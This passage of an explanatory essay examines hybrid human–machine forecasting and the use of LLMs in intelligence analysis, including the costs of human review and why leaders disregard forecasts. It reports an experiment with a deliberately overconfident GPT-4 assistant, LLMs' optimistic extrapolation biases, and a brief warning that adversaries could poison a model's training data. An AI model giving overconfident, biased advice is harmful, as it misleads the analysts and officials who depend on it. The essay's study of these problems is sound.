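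Joseph and Atanasov tested the method on clinical trials. Pandemic PACT's *Time-Sensitive Human Forest and Model Forecasts for COVID-19 Vaccine and Treatment Trials* describes a $200,000 grant for a tournament in 2020 and 2021 that would compare the crowd, machine-learning models and combinations of the two. A second grant of $291,221 supported similar work on cancer treatments, according to the research database Grantome. *Human Forest vs. Random Forest in Time-Sensitive COVID-19 Clinical Trial Prediction* (Atanasov, Joseph and colleagues, 2022) compared the human method with its machine counterpart.

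Joseph told The Futurists that the project had three groups of forecasters: superforecasters, life-science professionals, and lay people with no background in forecasting or biomedicine. She said that the lay people outperformed the professionals, and credited much of this to how the system presented information. She gave no figures and did not say how the superforecasters compared. The groups may also have differed in motivation or time spent, because researchers cannot assign expertise at random. If her result holds, the software may have given lay people most of the benefit of specialist knowledge. That would support using hybrids, but it would also suggest that the human part of the work may need less expertise than it seems to.

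### LLM assistants and the best bots

A forecaster can argue with an LLM about the evidence as well as look at its numerical forecast. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues tested this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) with 991 people, who each answered six forecasting questions. Some had an assistant instructed to follow superforecasters' methods. Others had one that the researchers deliberately made overconfident and prone to neglect base rates. Both assistants ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

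Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent compared with the control group. Without one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the gain was 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the overconfident one. Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant still helped. Perhaps people ignored its worst advice, or even an overconfident forecast was a better starting point than their own guesses. Six questions are too few to tell. An assistant that is overconfident about the wrong outcome could do serious damage.

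Like SAGE, this experiment measured how much machines improve human forecasts, but the case for hybrids now depends more on how much people improve machine forecasts. In 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the leading models appeared to beat the human crowd on 464 questions but were still significantly worse than a group of experts. An organisation with access to such experts then had good reason to consult them. Professionals and bots performed almost equally well in 2026, so the benefit of consulting experts is now harder to predict.

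The professionals' small lead over the machines in the 2026 Metaculus contests does not show how accurate their forecasts would be if combined. The data would suit a test of this because the two sides forecast separately, but both read much of the same news, so they may still make some of the same mistakes.

Under the averaging formula, if the two sides have equal Brier scores, their average beats both by D/4 whenever they disagree. Averaging forecasts that are typically 10 percentage points apart would improve the score by only 0.0025, which may not justify the cost of ten professionals. At 40 points apart, the improvement would be 0.04, or 16 times as much.

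## Overreliance and accountability in intelligence analysis

### The 2015 argument

Joseph's remarks on AI in her 2015 essay start from the volume of open sources, the public material that analysts have to read. *What ChatGPT Can and Can't Do for Intelligence* (Coulthart, Keller and Young, 2023) cites figures from the intelligence scholars Nick Hare and Peter Coghill on how much this reading has grown. Keeping up with everything about a single second-tier country took about 20,000 words of reading a day in 1995 and closer to 200,000 in 2015. At 250 words a minute, the 2015 amount would take more than 13 hours a day.

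Joseph expected AI to help analysts filter this material and agencies to depend more and more on algorithms. She wrote that accountability would then "dictate putting human analysts at the front and center" to offset the limits of computation. SOIF lists another essay on open sources that she wrote for the same Zurich network, *Open Source Indicators and Asymmetric Advantage in Security Planning*.

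In the 2015 essay, accountability partly means grading analysts on their accuracy. Joseph was arguing against Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst who thought geopolitics was too uncertain for such grading and doubted that teaching analysts about their biases helped. She agreed with him that analysts should keep challenging their assumptions, but argued that the Good Judgment Project had refuted him on grading and training.

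Joseph did not separate two meanings of accountability. One is keeping score, which an agency can do for a machine as well as for a person. Putting people in charge therefore requires accountability in the ordinary sense, in which somebody has to explain a judgment and bear the consequences if it was careless.

Her one-sentence argument rests on three premises: algorithms have limits, somebody must answer for a judgment, and a human analyst in charge can detect the machine's errors. She stated the first two and only implied the third, by calling analysts a "counterbalance".

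Algorithms and people both have limits, and an algorithm with many faults may still be more accurate than the analyst who reviews its work.

Someone must answer for a judgment, however accurate machines become. In *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. Politicians can't sit in on a foreign government's deliberations, so they delegate the watching and interpretation to an intelligence service. An analyst who uses an LLM delegates part of that work again, often to a private company's product. Harford points out that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is uneasy about powerful companies controlling the systems that make them.

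Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said at a conference session in June 2026 that she wanted machine predictions to take her up to the point of decision, but "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone acts, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2026). Kayyem's rule concerns the decision to act, but Joseph wanted people at the centre of the analysis as well. That is harder to justify because it depends on people being good at finding errors. If an analyst approves whatever the machine produces, the report hasn't really been checked, but readers may trust it more because an analyst signed it.

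### Can people catch a machine's errors?

One experiment suggests that consulting an LLM can worsen people's judgment. For *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to their peers. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

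Parra-Moyano and colleagues think several things contributed: ChatGPT relied on past trends and lacked emotional caution, the managers deferred to its apparent authority, and the social dynamics of the peer groups held people back. They recommend combining AI with discussion and critical thinking.

Everyone was forecasting the same company's share price, which is a narrow test because a sudden jump could have made the optimists look like better forecasters. The shift towards optimism is firmer evidence, since it doesn't depend on where the price went. The comparison also can't distinguish bad advice from bad use of good advice, because that would require scoring ChatGPT's own forecasts. Consulting an LLM doesn't always make forecasts worse, since in the experiment with GPT-4 assistants, even the deliberately overconfident assistant made people more accurate.

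The optimism may have come from the model. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, showed LLMs the past returns of individual shares and asked for short-term forecasts. Such returns tend to reverse, but the LLMs forecast that trends would continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges of likely outcomes were too narrow. A model with these biases would give poor advice on a share that had risen as far as Nvidia's.

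Clifton Green discussed this research in a January 2026 talk. According to *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026), the models could explain the biases they displayed, and better prompts reduced the extrapolation only modestly.

People extrapolate in much the same way, which makes human review less effective. An analyst who shares the machine's bias will find its mistaken forecast sensible and approve it. Reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the machine, and averaging forecasts is worthwhile for the same reason.

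Joseph told The Futurists that biases are very hard to mitigate even when people are aware of them, and that most people would struggle to name one. She sounded more hopeful in 2015, when she stressed how much training had achieved. She was talking about human judgment in general and did not mention deference to machines. But if biases are as hard to mitigate as she told The Futurists, warning analysts that an LLM may be wrong will not be enough to make them check its output.

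Joseph tries to teach nuance, and her example of people lacking it was the start of the pandemic, when frightened people fixated on whichever drugs were in the news with little sense of the science behind them. She did not extend the example to LLMs, but a fluent LLM summary could have a similar effect if readers remember its main point but forget its qualifications.

### LLMs in intelligence work

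In 2023, Coulthart and colleagues tried GPT-4 on analysts' tasks, including Heuer's "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which the analyst compares each piece of evidence with several possible explanations. They applied the method to whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The most likely hypothesis in GPT-4's analysis was that Russia would use them only as a bargaining tool. The researchers compared the result to a first draft by an entry-level analyst.

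They also had GPT-4 criticise the Iran section of the US intelligence agencies' 2023 threat assessment. It picked out vague wording and suggested adding a timeline for a possible Iranian nuclear weapon. Here the model checks the analysts' work, which reverses the roles in Joseph's argument.

Some of the limits they met have since disappeared. They could give GPT-4 only two news articles at a time to summarise, whereas current systems draw on hundreds of sources for one forecast. Their warnings about people have held up better. They feared that analysts would become less willing to check original sources, and that LLMs trained on other LLMs' text would reinforce existing ways of thinking. They also warned that an adversary could plant false material in a model's training data.

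LLMs now also influence analysis before there is a draft to review, because analysts can ask them to frame problems and propose hypotheses. Someone who reads only the finished report may never notice an explanation that the LLM left out. Junior analysts could also lose the long exchanges with senior colleagues that teach them to judge evidence, which would weaken human checks when they become reviewers themselves.

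Proposals for US intelligence agencies include labelling what AI contributed to a report and recording the prompts. Agencies would also compare several models, teach analysts about the faults of LLMs, preserve formal dissent, and audit AI-derived judgments that turn out to be wrong.

Labels and records would help an investigator trace an error, which serves accountability, but they don't make an analyst more likely to catch it in time. Comparing models is less useful than it seems if they were trained on much the same text. An audit of failures alone would also be one-sided, because it would miss cases where an analyst overruled a machine that was right.

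The CIA plans to adopt AI without waiting for these problems to be solved. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said a "risk-free approach to emerging tech" does not exist and that it had to be aggressive. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, goes further in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warning that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it knows it. Delay has drawbacks, but an agency can correct mistakes only if somebody notices them, and fast adoption leaves less time to look for them.

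### When human review costs accuracy

Human review of AI forecasts takes time. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI forecast by the company FutureSearch, on a question about events up to 2040, that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. An analyst who spent one minute on each source would need about three and a half hours. FutureSearch estimated the probability at 7 per cent and Preseen at 8.8 per cent. A human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the question. Her estimate was similar to the other two, but the ambiguity was worth knowing about.

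Review can also introduce errors. Suppose a machine writes a report containing 100 factual claims. The reviewer catches 40 per cent of the false claims but wrongly "corrects" 5 per cent of the true ones. The table shows the average result for three hypothetical machines.

| False claims before review | Errors the reviewer fixes | Errors the reviewer adds | False claims after review |
|---|---|---|---|
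| 20 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.75 | 7.75 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row but helps only with the least accurate machine. At these rates, review does more harm than good when fewer than about 11 in 100 claims are false. An agency could measure its own reviewers' rates by planting known errors in some reports and counting how many errors they catch and how many true claims they spoil. This would apply Joseph's demand for benchmarks to human reviewers.

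Cautious officials can similarly make probabilities less accurate. Suppose that events to which a machine gives 90 per cent happen nine times in ten. An official who lowers every such forecast to 70 per cent, without further evidence, worsens the average Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13. The increase of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 change in the forecast.

The official can expect to gain only by knowing something the forecast does not already reflect. Analysts with access to secret reports may well know such things, which is a good reason to involve them. But this advantage may shrink because agencies can also give their own models classified data, as Coulthart and colleagues foresaw.

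A wrong date in a background paper matters less than a false report that an army is mobilising, so an agency might accept some extra mistakes to catch the most dangerous ones. It could reserve human review for judgments that might lead to military action and for questions on which its analysts have their own information. A named official would answer for the choice of system, its record and the rules for overriding it. That would meet the need for someone to be responsible, but most forecasts would go out without an analyst "front and center".

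### Why leaders ignore good forecasts

Better machines and reviewers don't help if the person in charge disregards the forecast. One of the hosts of The Futurists compared the epidemiologists who had predicted the pandemic for years to Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Joseph replied that disbelief was only a small part of the problem, and that leaders also have political liabilities and personal incentives, including greed and the desire for power. In her experience, the person with the most money, power or seniority usually makes high-level decisions however he or she wants.

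Joseph offered this as an observation and gave no data. If she is right, more accurate forecasts would not solve the problem, because these leaders may believe a forecast and still have reasons to ignore it. Suppose a president would lose ten points of popularity by preparing for a disaster, but only eight from the disaster itself, because others would share the blame. A president who cared only about popularity would have no reason to prepare, even if the forecast put the chance of disaster at 100 per cent.

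Kayyem's standard for disaster management shows how such incentives arise. She counts 4,000 deaths as a success if 100,000 people would otherwise have died. But voters see the 4,000 deaths and have to trust that another 96,000 were prevented.

Joseph said that consensus matters in a small field because anyone who departs from it and is wrong risks their reputation. Tetlock similarly said at the Harvard session that prominent forecasters gain little by giving explicit numbers, since "the best they can do is tie". Machine forecasts could help because an analyst can cite an unpopular number without having to produce it themselves.

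Analysts still have to pass on an AI system's forecast. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that a campaign of firings and clearance revocations is teaching US intelligence officers that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. Staff who fear for their jobs can leave an AI forecast out of a briefing as easily as a colleague's, or avoid asking the system awkward questions.

Some forecasts go unused because they answer questions no policymaker asked. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the same session that researchers should start with what policymakers care about instead of with the academic literature. His advice would help officials who want to use forecasts but find them irrelevant, though not those who benefit from ignoring them.

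Accurate forecasts can do some good even when leaders are unwilling to act on them. A public forecast from a source with a long, scored record makes inaction harder to excuse afterwards, and so more politically damaging. Joseph said that she and her colleagues try to analyze decisions that went wrong and find where the mistakes were made. Investigators could do this more easily if leaders had to record which forecasts they saw and why they overrode them, but the most senior leaders are also the most able to refuse.
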